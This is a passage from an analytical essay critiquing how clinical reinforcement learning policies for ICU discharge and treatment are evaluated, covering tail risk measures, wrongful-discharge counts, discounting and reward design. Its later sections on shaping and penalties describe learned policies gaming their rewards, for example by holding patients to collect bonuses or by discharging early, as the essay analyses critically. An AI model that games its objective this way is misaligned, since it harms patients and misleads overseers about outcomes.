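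In *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero (2026) use the distribution of returns in training to give similar patients similar prospects. Their simulated patients represent about 16.7 million Black and White Americans aged 50 to 54 who have never had a heart attack or stroke. Each year, the policy chooses among 21 intensities of blood pressure treatment, from no drugs to five, each at a half or a standard dose. The yearly reward is a quality-of-life weight for the patient's health, minus 0.001 for each half dose and 0.002 for each standard dose. Returns are therefore measured in discounted quality-adjusted life years (γ = 0.97), and a doctor could interpret a CVaR in those units.

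The method groups patients by low, intermediate or high cardiovascular risk. After a first round of ordinary distributional training, the patient with the highest expected return in each group becomes its reference. Training then continues with an added penalty on the largest difference between any two patients' return distributions in the group. After each update, the algorithm checks whether a patient's estimated distribution is within a set tolerance of the reference's. If it isn't, the algorithm mixes the estimate with the patient's previous one, or with the reference's distribution if that isn't enough. Chen and Marrero report that this increased both the number of quality-adjusted life years and their consistency relative to other reinforcement learning methods.

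That claim is about other learned policies, not clinicians, and the final policy still picks the action with the highest expected return. In Chen and Marrero's simulation, each patient has their own risks of heart attack and stroke. Mixing one patient's estimated distribution with a luckier patient's changes the estimate but not those risks. Chen and Marrero interpret one of their convergence results as a guarantee that an update will never make a patient's outcomes worse, but the result only bounds the distance between two estimates.

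The choice of distance matters as well. They call theirs the 2-Wasserstein distance, but the formula they print adds up squared differences between cumulative distributions, which is how Böck and colleagues define a different measure, the Cramér distance. The 2-Wasserstein distance compares quantiles:

W₂ = √( ∫₀¹ (q_A(u) − q_B(u))² du )

Cramér distance and 2-Wasserstein distance treat rare harms very differently. If every patient has a return of +1 under a policy, changing the return to −10 for the 1% who are wrongly discharged changes the distribution by 0.03 in Cramér distance and by 1.1 in 2-Wasserstein distance. Lowering everyone's return to 0.95 instead, the effect of one day's delay, changes it by 0.22 and 0.05 respectively. The delay is therefore about seven times as large a change as the wrongful discharges under the printed formula, which gives the Cramér distance, whereas the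 wrongful discharges are 22 times as large a change as the delay under a true 2-Wasserstein distance.

### What a mean and a standard deviation leave open

Many studies already have the whole distribution of rewards but publish only its average. *ALPACA* (2026) tests each policy on the same 1,000 simulated patients with Alzheimer's disease. Its clinician baseline, a model trained to imitate recorded prescriptions, has an average total reward of −13.72, compared with −17.81 for no medication. The learned policies beat both, with p-values below 0.001, but the paper notes that results differ substantially between patients. Averaging the 50 lowest total rewards under each policy would give its CVaR at 5% without further simulation.

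If every policy starts from the same simulated patients, a researcher can also count those who do worse under one policy than under another. Two policies can have identical return distributions and still harm different people, because F shows how many patients did badly but not which ones. Even if one policy first-order dominates another, some patients may do worse under it.

An average and a standard deviation aren't enough to compare two policies, as the invented policies A and B showed, and *Auto-ALS* provides a published case. Auto-ALS adapts Virtu-ALS, software that teaches students and junior staff to treat emergencies, for use by learning algorithms. The algorithm has 49 actions, which include examining the simulated patient, giving drugs and using a defibrillator. One of them, Finish, ends the episode. Liventsev, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PhilHumans*, count the episode as a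 success if the patient then has a clear airway, oxygen saturation of at least 88%, at least 8 breaths a minute and a mean arterial pressure of at least 60 mmHg. Choosing Finish before the patient meets these criteria resembles a wrongful discharge. The algorithm must also act to get information, such as attaching a cuff and viewing the monitor to get the blood pressure. According to the *Auto-ALS* documentation, an episode also ends if the patient recovers or dies.

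Liventsev and colleagues report results for two programs from a thesis by R. Bhalwankar on reinforcement learning for sepsis and emergency care. One used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), with no medical knowledge. The other also had common-sense rules, written in a formal logic about the order of events. The results are as follows:

| Row | N | Mean discounted return | Standard deviation |
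|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 781 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 781 | −4.04 | 7.03 |

The paper doesn't make clear which row belongs to which program. The caption mentions the program with rules first, which suggests that it is row 1, but the table of training settings lists the other program first. The paper also doesn't define N. If N counts episodes, the standard deviations describe the spread across simulated patients. But both programs updated their policies every 2,048 steps, and a training run of 1.6 million steps would contain 781 full updates, so N may count updates instead. The returns may then be averages recorded during training, and the standard deviations would mostly reflect how each program improved. The comparison includes no clinician and no program that simply follows the emergency protocol.

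Suppose that N does count episodes. The 2021 paper gives the reward rule for an earlier version of the simulator: +1 for a successful Finish, −1 for a failed one, a small penalty for each time step and a penalty for each action outside the protocol. It doesn't state the size of the last two. Under this rule no return can exceed +1, and very different distributions still fit the second row:

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
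|---|---|---|
| Returns | 34% at −13.8, 66% at +1 | 1% at −74, 99% at −3.3 |
| Mean | −4.04 | −4.04 |
| Standard deviation | about 7.0 | about 7.0 |
| 5% quantile | −13.8 | −3.3 |
| CVaR at 5% | −13.8 | −17.5 |

In the first distribution, two thirds of the patients do as well as the simulator allows, while in the second none do. The quantile and CVaR rank the two distributions in opposite orders.

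If +1 is the maximum, the first possibility also has the mildest worst return. For any returns with maximum M, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the lowest return is at most μ − σ²/(M − μ), which here is −13.8. By the same formula, the program in the first row, which averaged 0.85, must have had at least one return of about −6 or lower. A reader would hardly guess this from the mean. A failed Finish subtracts only 1, so a return that low would have to come mainly from other penalties or from a later version of the reward rule.

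### Objections to tail measures

The most common complaint about CVaR is that its level is arbitrary. There is no medical reason to choose the worst 5% of patients over the worst 1% or 10%, and a researcher who tries several levels can report the most flattering one. Plotting CVaR at every level prevents this. In the running example, the expert leads at all levels up to 92%, so the choice hardly matters. When two curves cross near the levels people care about, the choice matters, and the researcher should fix the level before seeing the results. Using the average is also a choice of level, because the average is CVaR at 100%, and the reason to prefer that level has to come from the independence axiom.

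CVaR can also be inconsistent over time. The earlier example against independence shows this if a test separates the patients. Those who test negative have a return of 1 whatever happens. Those who test positive can have the steady treatment, which returns 0.4, or the risky one, which returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Before the test, CVaR at 50% is higher for a plan to use the risky treatment, but after a positive test it is higher for the steady one.

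One remedy is to keep the threshold c from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula fixed for the whole episode. In the example, c is 1. After a positive test, the steady treatment falls short of c by 0.6 on average and the risky one by 0.5, so the original plan is still the better one. With this remedy, the policy must track the reward collected so far. Another remedy is to apply CVaR separately at each step, which favours the steady treatment both before and after the test. This is consistent but more pessimistic, since it takes the worst cases of the worst cases, and its result no longer describes any stated share of patients.

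Inconsistency is a serious problem for a program that chooses actions by CVaR. It matters less for comparing two finished policies, because nobody replans halfway through, but the ranking still depends on whether the comparison includes the patients who tested negative. Any comparison by CVaR should therefore state which patients it includes and report high-risk groups separately.

The last objection, that comparing whole distributions doesn't fix a badly chosen reward, is the hardest to answer. Under the 2021 rule for Auto-ALS, a program that immediately picks Finish on a patient who can't breathe has a return of about −1, which is far better than the average of −4.04 in the second row and better than the worst cases in either row. CVaR would rank immediate abandonment above a long and clumsy attempt at resuscitation at any level low enough to include only the clumsy attempts. Harms that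 the reward omits, such as the secondary infections missing from Zhang and colleagues' reward, are no more visible in the tail than in the average.

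## The case for counting wrongful discharges separately

Both the average and the tail of the return depend on the penalty chosen for a wrongful discharge. A hospital that doesn't trust this penalty can leave wrongful discharges out of the return and count them separately, as drug trials do with serious side effects. In the running example, the learned policy wrongly discharges ten patients per thousand and the expert two, whatever the penalty. A doctor can understand those numbers without knowing anything about the reward.

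In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies*, Simha, Ortholand and colleagues (2026) treat survival and length of stay in intensive care as two aims that can't be combined into a single measure. They plot each discharge strategy by its mortality and average stay, and count it as an improvement on current care only if it is better on both.

People who prefer a separate count accept that hospitals trade safety against free beds, but they object to deciding how to make that trade inside a reward function, where the doctors and patients it affects may never see it.

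### A limit or a margin

One way to use the count is as a constraint:

maximize V(π) subject to w(π) ≤ L

Here w(π) is the share of patients whom the policy wrongly discharges, and L is a limit fixed in advance. The limit replaces the penalty for wrongful discharge in the reward. With L at 0.3%, the learned policy in the running example exceeds the limit, however many days it saves. A hospital could still use it for one patient in eight, chosen at random, and follow the expert for the rest. The combined rate would be 0.2% + 0.8%/8 = 0.3%, and the average stay would fall by a quarter of a day. Choosing the safest eighth of patients would do better than choosing at random.

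Algorithms often solve such problems by attaching a penalty to each wrongful discharge, raising it while the rate is above the limit and lowering it while the rate is below. For one hospital at one time, the limit is nearly equivalent to a fixed penalty, as a defender of averages could argue, but the two differ when conditions change. If beds become scarce and each saved day is worth more, the best policy under a fixed penalty may accept more wrongful discharges, while under a fixed limit the rate still can't exceed L.

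One odd consequence of the limit is that a policy with a wrongful-discharge rate of 0.30% is acceptable and one with 0.31% is not, however many days the second one saves. Expected utility has no such jump, because it changes in proportion to the rate. The best defence of the limit is practical, since a hospital can check a rate against it but has no way to check that a utility is correct.

A trial can use the expert's rate as the standard instead. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers state a margin δ beforehand and try to show that

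w(learned) − w(expert) < δ

Non-inferiority trials succeed if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below the margin δ. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown this, because with few events the interval may still include a large increase.

The choice of margin matters a great deal when the event is rare. With a margin of one percentage point, the learned policy would pass a large enough trial even with five times the expert's rate. A margin of 0.1 points would stop it. But if each accepted policy became the expert in the next trial, five acceptances could still raise the rate from 0.2% to 0.7%. A fixed limit on the rate, in addition to the margin, would prevent this.

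### Why the return can't supply the count

Researchers who already have returns might hope to work out the event rate from them. Write a patient's return as G = H − P·D, where D is 1 for a wrongful discharge and 0 otherwise, and H is everything else in the reward. Leaving discounting aside, the average is

E[G] = E[H] − P·w

Any rate w fits a given average, provided that E[H] makes up the difference, as the saved days did in the running example.

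Even the whole distribution of returns can fail to distinguish policies that differ in wrongful discharges. Suppose a correct discharge earns +1, a wrongful one earns −10, and each extra night in hospital subtracts 1. Policy C sends everyone home at once and is wrong for 1% of them. Policy D is never wrong, but it keeps 1% of its patients for eleven extra nights. Under either policy, 99% of patients have a return of +1 and 1% have −10. Any statistic computed from the distribution of returns, including the average, the quantiles and CVaR at every level, is therefore the same for both policies, even though only policy C wrongly discharges anyone.

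The return distribution gives the rate of wrongful discharges when nothing else in the reward can be as bad as a wrongful discharge. If H always lies between a and b, and P is larger than b − a, then every wrongful discharge has a return below a and every other episode has a return of at least a, so the rate is the share of returns below a. The running example meets this condition, since a negative return there always means a wrongful discharge. Rewards with many terms often fail it, and even when they meet it, the average return doesn't give the rate.

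Recent work still derives event rates from returns. *DeepEN* (2025), which presents a learned policy for tube feeding in intensive care, estimates mortality at 18.8% for that policy, 22.8% for clinicians and 25.2% for a guideline. Like the earlier sepsis and ventilator estimates, these come from a curve relating return to mortality among clinicians' patients, so they can't reveal a harm that the return doesn't measure.

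A reward can also leave out the harm. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) uses records of 47,144 intensive care stays to study policies for pain relief. Rewarding only pain reduction led to actions associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge, whereas policies whose reward also included survival were associated with lower mortality. Nobody could have found this difference from the pain scores alone, though the effects were modest and come from records, not a trial.

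### What to count

A separate count needs an observable event, and death is the least ambiguous. Obermeyer, Cohn and colleagues counted deaths within seven days of discharge in *Early death after discharge from emergency departments* (2017), using claims from Medicare, a US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They tried to leave out patients whose death was foreseeable, such as those with cancer or in hospice care, and their exclusions removed 43% of visits. Of the remaining 10,093,678 discharges, 12,375 (0.12%) were followed by death within seven days.

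Obermeyer and colleagues warn against reading these deaths as evidence of error. Some of the patients might have died in the hospital too, and 2.3% of those with a known cause of death died of a narcotic overdose, which a later discharge might not have prevented. A seven-day count also misses slower deaths and all nonfatal injuries. A longer window includes more of the slower deaths, but also more deaths unrelated to the discharge.

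Returns to intensive care are more frequent. *Predictors of and hospital-level variation in intensive care unit readmissions in Japan* covers 552,545 patients in 401 hospitals between 2018 and 2023. *Incidence, risk and impact of ICU readmission on patient outcomes* covers 2,955 patients in Nepal, and *ICU Readmission and In-Hospital Mortality Rates for Patients Discharged from the ICU* covers 1,190 patients who survived intensive care between 2015 and 2020.

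| Event after discharge | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | US emergency departments | 0.12% |
| Return to intensive care within 2 days | Japan | 0.9% |
| Return to intensive care within 2 days | Nepal | 2.3% |
| Return to intensive care during the same hospital stay | Japan | 4.0% |
| Return to intensive care | Nepal | 5.7% |
| Return to intensive care during the same hospital stay | The 1,190 survivors | 10.6% |

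Differences in definition probably explain part of this range. In the American records that Simha and colleagues used, about 12% of discharged patients returned within a day, many times the share who returned within two days in Japan. Clinical practice can hardly differ that much, and the American figure may include some transfers between units.

*Readmissions to a Surgical Intensive Care Unit* also reports a high death rate among readmitted patients, 27.1% of whom died in hospital, against 1.48% of the others. But counting readmissions misses patients who die without returning to intensive care. Among the 1,190 survivors, 126 returned, while 192 died on the ward without returning. A hospital that stopped readmitting such patients would lower its count of returns and might well increase deaths.

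Returns and deaths can even move in opposite directions. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2020), in *Ambulatory Follow-up and Outcomes Among Medicare Beneficiaries After Emergency Department Discharge*, studied about 9.5 million emergency discharges. Patients who had a follow-up visit were more likely to be admitted to hospital later but less likely to die within 30 days. This may be because doctors at these visits found problems in time and sent patients back, in which case some of the returns were successes.

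Clinician review is the most direct measure, because a reviewer can read the notes from the day of discharge and judge whether the patient was fit to leave. But it is slow, and reviewers who know that a patient died may judge the decision more harshly. They should therefore see only the notes written before the discharge and not know which policy recommended it. Reviewers will still disagree. When three emergency physicians classified diagnoses as life-limiting or not for Obermeyer and colleagues, their initial agreement was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging individual discharges is surely harder.

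Review, unlike follow-up, can be used to judge a discharge that a learned policy only recommended, because the reviewer relies on the notes up to that moment.

### The intensive care discharge study

Lejarza and colleagues compared policies by discounted cost but also reported unsuccessful discharges and length of stay. They used 51,675 stays from MIMIC-III, with γ = 0.95, and repeated the analysis on 50 random divisions of the data. Besides the learned policy and the clinicians' recorded decisions, they tested two random policies. One used a fair coin flip every 12 hours to decide on discharge. The other held back as many of the clinicians' discharges as the learned policy did, but picked the patients at random.

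An unsuccessful discharge costs more in this study than the stated penalty suggests, because the end state charges the penalty again in every later period. At a penalty of 3, the charges add up to 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. The main cost comparison used this setting. As a check, Lejarza and colleagues varied the number of health states and averaged the bounds over five models for each:

| Health states | Learned policy, upper bound on average cost | Clinicians, lower bound on average cost |
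|---|---|---|
| 350 | 16.81 | 18.41 |
| 400 | 16.17 | 18.36 |
| 450 | 15.50 | 18.20 |

The learned policy has the lower cost in every row. The separate outcomes show how it changes care, and they depend heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty | Change in average stay, against clinicians | Change in unsuccessful discharges, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 0.88 days shorter | −2.00 |
| About 3 | 2.4 days longer | −2.83 |

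The paper's headline result, fewer unsuccessful discharges and shorter stays, holds at a penalty of about 2. At a penalty of 3, which the main cost comparison uses, patients stay much longer. The discounted costs alone do not show this.

Lejarza and colleagues also plot a distribution of costs for each policy, but it shows the averages from their resampling, not the costs of individual patients. A plot of individual costs would have been much more useful. By the paper's equations, a patient discharged successfully after t periods of care has a cost of 20 × (1 − 0.95^t), which is always below 20. At a penalty of 3, a patient whose discharge failed has a cost of 20 + 37 × 0.95^t, which is always above 20. The share of patients with costs above 20 would therefore have been the rate of unsuccessful discharge.

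The reported fall in unsuccessful discharges is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper appears to calculate the percentage of unsuccessful discharges only among patients whom a policy discharged within the recorded stay. If the learned policy kept a patient longer than the clinicians did, a simulation estimated the expected length of stay, but the eventual discharge doesn't seem to count toward the percentage. The second random policy held back as many patients as the learned policy did, and its percentage was about the same as the clinicians'. So the learned policy was evidently good at identifying risky patients, but this doesn't show that keeping them longer would have made their discharges safe.

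The main comparison left out patients who died in hospital, and including them could also change the result. The full data had 15,445 such patients, about 43 for every 100 who left alive. If the learned policy had discharged even one in twenty of them, the extra failures would have cancelled out the two per hundred it seemed to prevent.

### Discharges in a simulator

In a simulated comparison, the model of the patient determines when an episode ends, and it can be badly wrong. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 intensive care admissions. They selected patients for whom the policy recommended unusually aggressive treatment or the model predicted surprisingly good results. For each one, they simulated five courses under the learned policy and compared them with the real course and the medical notes.

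One patient was recovering well after heart surgery. The policy recommended restarting fluids and vasopressors, and in two of the five simulations she left intensive care within four hours of receiving them. Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and the doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment. He was alive after 90 days in all five simulations, two of which ended within the first four hours.

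Ji and colleagues then looked for the cause across the whole dataset. The AI Clinician's data cover at most 20 four-hour steps per patient. When a stay lasted longer, the code cut it off and attached the patient's eventual survival or death to the last step, as if care had ended there. But under the Markov assumption, the model's probabilities can't depend on how many steps have passed, so to match the overall number of endings, it has to predict too many before step 20. Ji and colleagues confirmed that simulated courses were too short even when the simulation followed the clinicians' treatment choices.

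The simulated discharges were also medically implausible. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and watch them for a while before they leave intensive care.

| Courses ending in discharge and survival | On vasopressors in the last step | On a large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Simulations under the learned policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Ji and colleagues suggest that the four-hour steps contribute to this. The data record only the highest dose in each step, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last step looks the same as one who left while still on it. The learned policy recommended vasopressors far more often than clinicians gave them. Of the 100 states where clinicians most rarely chose the policy's preferred action, clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 99, while the policy recommended one in 87. Four-hour steps are common in other studies,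 and several listed in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) combine them with evaluation only on past records.

This finding is about the model, since the AI Clinician chooses drugs and fluids but doesn't decide on discharge. It is still a strong argument for separate counts, because each of those implausible discharges earned the full reward for survival, which raised the average and improved the tail. Counting the patients discharged while on vasopressors exposed the error.

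### The opposite error

The main objection to a limit on wrongful discharges is that a policy can meet it by discharging no one. Simha and colleagues provide an extreme case. They used data from 82,480 intensive care admissions to model how patients change, then simulated discharge strategies to estimate 90-day outcomes. A strict strategy, adapted from criteria for nurse-led discharge, released patients only when every vital sign and laboratory value was within set limits. A looser one kept only patients with signs of severe instability, such as very low blood pressure.

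| Strategy | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths after discharge | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice, simulated | 6.2% | 12.9% | 3.4 days |
| Loose | 3.6% | 14.4% | 1.8 days |
| Strict | 85.5% | 0.5% | 40.6 days |

The strict strategy is by far the safest when judged by deaths after discharge. Its total mortality of 86% isn't believable, and Simha and colleagues call the estimates for long stays too extreme. They also found no recorded discharges that matched the strategy. But its 40-day stays show that a policy judged only by deaths after discharge can lead to very long stays.

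The loose strategy has more deaths after discharge than current practice but fewer deaths in total (18.0% against 19.1%), so it looks harmful or helpful depending on which count a researcher uses. Deaths should therefore be counted from the same starting point under every policy, such as admission, so that discharging patients sooner doesn't by itself change the count. The apparent reduction in total deaths is uncertain, because after the first 12 hours fewer than ten recorded discharges at each step matched the strategy.

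Needless stays also expose patients to hospital infections and can keep a sicker patient out of a bed. The sicker patient may not be part of the evaluation, in which case neither the return nor the wrongful-discharge count for the patient who stayed includes that harm.

*Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (Liu, Schechtman and colleagues, 2026) accounts for crowding by penalizing each patient above a capacity of 20 as well as each expected readmission. When Liu and colleagues raised the readmission penalty from 5 to 125, the best policy came close to keeping everyone for the maximum of eight days. A hospital that keeps everyone that long also never finds out who could have left safely on day four, because it observes readmissions only after the stays that patients actually had.

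Their preferred policy sets a target number of patients and each day discharges those who would gain least from staying until the hospital reaches that target. Because arrivals vary, similar patients leave after different lengths of stay, and the hospital can learn from the results. In simulations based on 17,947 patients from an Indiana hospital, this policy produced better risk estimates than policies that discharge patients at a fixed or adjustable risk threshold.

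The usual reply to the objection is to report both errors, which Obermeyer and colleagues call avoidable admission and avoidable harm. Their data show why the rates need a common denominator. The fifth of hospitals with the lowest admission rates discharged 85% of emergency patients, and 0.27% of those discharged died within a week. In the fifth with the highest admission rates, the figures were 44% and 0.08%. Per 1,000 patients seen, the high-admission hospitals had about 0.35 deaths after discharge, compared with 2.3 at the low-admission hospitals, but admitted 410 more patients. That is roughly 210 extra admissions for each death fewer after discharge. Death rates per discharge alone would not show those admissions. This comparison is between different hospitals and leaves out deaths among admitted patients, so it doesn't estimate what admitting more people would achieve.

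Reporting both outcomes shows how much extra care a policy uses to prevent one failure. Lejarza and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Shi and colleagues in which readmission risk fell from 32% to 28% as the average stay rose from 3.33 to 3.55 days, or 5.5 extra days of care per readmission prevented. In Lejarza and colleagues' own results, raising the penalty from about 2 to about 3 adds 3.28 days per patient and reduces unsuccessful discharges by a further 0.83 percentage points, or nearly 400 extra days of intensive care per unsuccessful discharge prevented.

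## How large the penalty should be, and what discounting does to it

In the running example, the learned policy has the higher average when the penalty for a wrongful discharge is 10, and the expert has it when the penalty is 20. The ranking changes at the penalty that makes the two averages equal:

0.95 × (0.99 − 0.01P) = 0.8574 × (0.998 − 0.002P)

The solution is P ≈ 10.9. At P = 12 the expert already leads by 0.009.

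A doctor can hardly judge whether 10.9 is too high or too low, so it helps to express the same comparison in hospital days. Over 1,000 patients, the learned policy saves 2,000 hospital days compared with the expert but wrongly discharges eight more people, or 250 days saved per extra wrongful discharge. Someone who would accept 250 more hospital days to prevent one wrongful discharge should prefer the expert.

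The reward in this example never mentions the cost of a hospital day. Days are costly only because the discount factor γ shrinks a reward that comes later, so the break-even penalty depends heavily on γ:

| γ per day | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 21.7 |
| 0.95 | 10.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 |
| 1 | None: the expert leads at any penalty |

The size of a penalty matters only relative to the other rewards. When the reward counts only survival and there is no discounting, the policy with fewer deaths has the higher average whether the penalty P is 1 or 1,000. The size of P matters when the reward also counts time, drug doses or better blood pressure.

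### When to discharge one patient

The penalty also implies a rule for individual patients. Suppose that discharging a patient today would be wrong with probability p. The expected reward is (1 − p) − pP, or 1 − p(1 + P). If waiting is worth V, discounted back to today, discharge is the better choice only when

p < (1 − V)/(1 + P)

Suppose a patient's risk is 1% on day 1 and would be 0.2% on day 3. With P = 10, waiting is worth 0.95² × (0.998 − 0.02) = 0.8826, so the threshold is 0.1174/11, or 1.07%, and the patient goes home. With P = 20, the threshold is 0.64% and the patient stays. If the risk fell to 0.2% by day 2 instead, the threshold would be 0.64% even with P = 10, because the reward from waiting would be discounted for one day rather than two.

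A model that predicts only today's risk is therefore not enough to apply the rule, which also requires an estimate of how much safer the patient would be later. In the example, the decision at P = 10 also depends on distinguishing 1% from 1.07%, which is more precision than a risk model is likely to have.

Discharge has a negative expected return if p is above 1/(1 + P), which is 9.1% at P = 10. Discounting shrinks this loss the longer the policy delays discharge, so the policy never discharges a patient who will not improve, even though the extra days do no medical good.

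### What discounting does to late harm

With γ = 0.99 and four-hour steps, a death ten days later is 60 steps away and counts at 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55% of its stated penalty. The same γ has a very different effect with other step lengths:

| Step length | Steps in ten days | Weight of a death ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 240 | 9% |
| 2 hours | 120 | 30% |
| 4 hours | 60 | 55% |
| 8 hours | 30 | 74% |
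| 1 day | 10 | 90% |

Discounting per step complicates comparisons between step lengths. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained sepsis policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours and found that one- and two-hour steps gave the best overall results in one of their two training set-ups. They report a single discount factor for training, 0.99. Their patient records run for up to 80 hours, so a reward at the end of the longest records was discounted to 45% of its value with one-hour steps and 90% with eight-hour steps. This gap may explain some of the difference between their policies. For evaluation they set γ to 1, which keeps discounting out of the final scores.

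In the running example, the discounted penalty for a wrongful discharge is 8.57 for the expert and 9.5 for the learned policy. The expert's penalty is smaller only because the error comes two days later, and no patient would consider it less serious for that reason. The comparison also depends on when the penalty is applied. If it were applied to both policies when the harm came to light, ten days after discharge, it would be multiplied by a further 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and the break-even penalty would rise from 10.9 to 18.2. A researcher who had chosen P = 15 would then favour the learned policy instead of the expert, with the same patients and the same errors.

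Discounting can be reasonable when it represents something real, such as the cost of a bed, but it also shrinks the penalty for later harm. Setting γ to 1 and subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each day accounts for that cost separately, so a wrongful discharge carries the same penalty whenever it happens. At 0.05 per day, the break-even penalty in the running example is 11.5, close to the original figure.

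Lejarza and colleagues did penalize each 12-hour period of intensive care, but they also discounted. They said discounting had no practical significance in their problem, although their equations suggest that it did. With their failure penalty of 3, discharging a patient whose chance of failure is p carries an expected total penalty of 57p. Waiting one period and then discharging carries an expected total penalty of 1 + 0.95 × 57p′, where p′ is the chance of failure after the wait. For a patient with a 10% chance of failure, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by at least 1.3 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95, a reduction of 0.24 points would be enough, because the repeated penalties for a failed discharge would add up to 300 instead of 60.

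The same equations reproduce the problem that patients who will not improve may never be discharged. Keeping a patient forever lowers the reward by 20, so at a penalty of 3 it scores better than any discharge with more than a 35% chance of failure. Lejarza and colleagues acknowledge that their policy could in principle keep a patient indefinitely. As the penalty approached zero, the policy discharged everyone.

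### Deaths that count as successes

A large penalty does not discourage a harm that the reward counts as a success. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, studied 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan. Each day, their policy decides whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass excess fluid. The reward is −100 if the patient dies in hospital and +100 if the patient leaves alive, even if they die at home the next morning.

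The policy is otherwise cautious. It groups patients into 60 states, leaves the decision to clinicians in 36 of them and departs from their usual choice in only two. Among stays that included those two states, Lee and colleagues estimated that it would cut in-hospital mortality from 3.8% to 2.2%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Because these figures exclude deaths after discharge, a treatment that got patients out sooner but left some of them to die at home could produce the same result.

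Discounting makes little difference here because each step lasts a day and the policy covers at most eight days. The end of the record matters much more, as it does in Sun and Tang's study. There, the reward is +100 if the patient is alive at discharge or at the end of the record and 0 otherwise, so a patient still in intensive care after 80 hours would apparently count as a survivor.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, defend ending follow-up at discharge from intensive care. They argue that a policy can be judged only on what it controls, and that one penalized for a death 60 days after discharge might learn not to discharge patients it had stabilized. The argument is fair for drug doses, since much can happen in 60 days, but poor for a policy that decides on discharge, because such a policy mainly affects the patient's condition after leaving. A shorter follow-up after discharge,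 perhaps a week or a month, would leave out many unrelated deaths without treating every discharge as a success.

*Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) avoids choosing a penalty by maximizing the probability that a patient survives the stay in intensive care. This is a clear objective for choosing treatments, but a policy that could also discharge patients would maximize it by discharging every patient immediately.

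### What happened when researchers changed the reward

Deaths are infrequent and come late, so many researchers add smaller rewards during treatment, a practice called reward shaping. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems, on the grounds that this is more suitable than a final outcome alone. *medDreamer* (2025) combines SOFA and lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, with a final reward for survival, using constant weights that clinicians set in advance. Each added term changes how large the penalty for death is relative to the rest of the reward.

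An early test of the size of the final reward shows how hard it is to learn much from such changes. Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019), in *Sepsis World Model*, trained policies in a simulator built from hospital records, with three rewards:

| Final reward | Added terms | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| ±15 | None | Mostly one action, very short episodes |
| ±1,000 | Penalty for more intense treatment | Less extreme actions, episodes still too short |
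| ±15 | Changes in SOFA and lactate | More realistic range of actions, episodes still very short |

The experiment raised the final reward from 15 to 1,000 and added the penalty for intense treatment at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. The treatment penalty more likely explains the milder treatment, because multiplying a final reward by a constant doesn't change which policy is best when the reward has no other component. The simulator also used a model to predict whether each patient died, and that model was right only about 87% of the time. A penalty of 1,000 for death is of little use if the simulator often applies it to the wrong patients. Kiani and colleagues compared the policies' actions, rewards and episode lengths, and suspected that the short episodes came from the part of the simulator that decides when care ends.

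Shaping can also reward a policy for keeping patients in hospital. Suppose the running example added a bonus b for each day a patient was stable in hospital. Waiting one day and then discharging safely would return b + 0.95, compared with 1 for a safe discharge now. With any bonus above 0.05 a day, waiting would return more than discharging, that day and every day after.

Xu and colleagues report this kind of failure in their 2026 study of sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. They compared rewards by how well each one tracked survival and efficient improvement, meaning progress towards normal measurements with low doses. Rewards that simply added physiological bonuses to a final reward tracked survival well but efficient improvement badly. Xu and colleagues concluded that policies trained on these rewards collected bonuses by keeping patients safe without making them better.

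That conclusion is plausible, but Xu and colleagues inferred it from properties of the reward and didn't observe any policy holding patients back. Their estimates of policy value give it little support. On ventilation, the combined reward scored −24.3, well above the −31.1 for a reward based on survival alone. On dialysis, the 95% intervals for all the learned policies overlap almost completely. Also, the reward used for scoring was written by a language model, as were the rewards they favour, and these may well encourage the same behaviour.

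Their remedy is to pay only for changes. It gives each state a health score Φ and makes the reward at each step γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state). Over a whole episode these terms cancel, leaving

γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

so a patient who stays at the same level earns no bonuses. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding such terms to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Xu and colleagues go further. They drop death from the reward altogether, subtract a cost for treatment and make the health score count for less as time passes, to discourage long stays. This may suit a policy that only chooses treatments. A discharge policy with the same reward could gain by sending patients home during a brief improvement, and nothing in the reward would penalize it if they died.

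### Ways to choose a penalty

The most direct way is to ask people. A researcher could offer a choice between leaving hospital safely in two days and leaving today with a risk p of a wrongful discharge, then change p until the person has no preference. In the running example, the safe option is worth 0.95², or 0.9025, so the answer gives

P = 0.0975/p − 1

Accepting a risk of at most 1% implies a penalty of 8.75, which favours the learned policy. A limit of 0.5% implies a penalty of 18.5, and 0.1% implies 96.5. People are poor at telling such small risks apart, so their answers will be rough. Still, a penalty obtained this way represents the views of the people asked, unlike most clinical rewards. Patients, doctors and managers may well give different answers, which a study should report separately instead of averaging.

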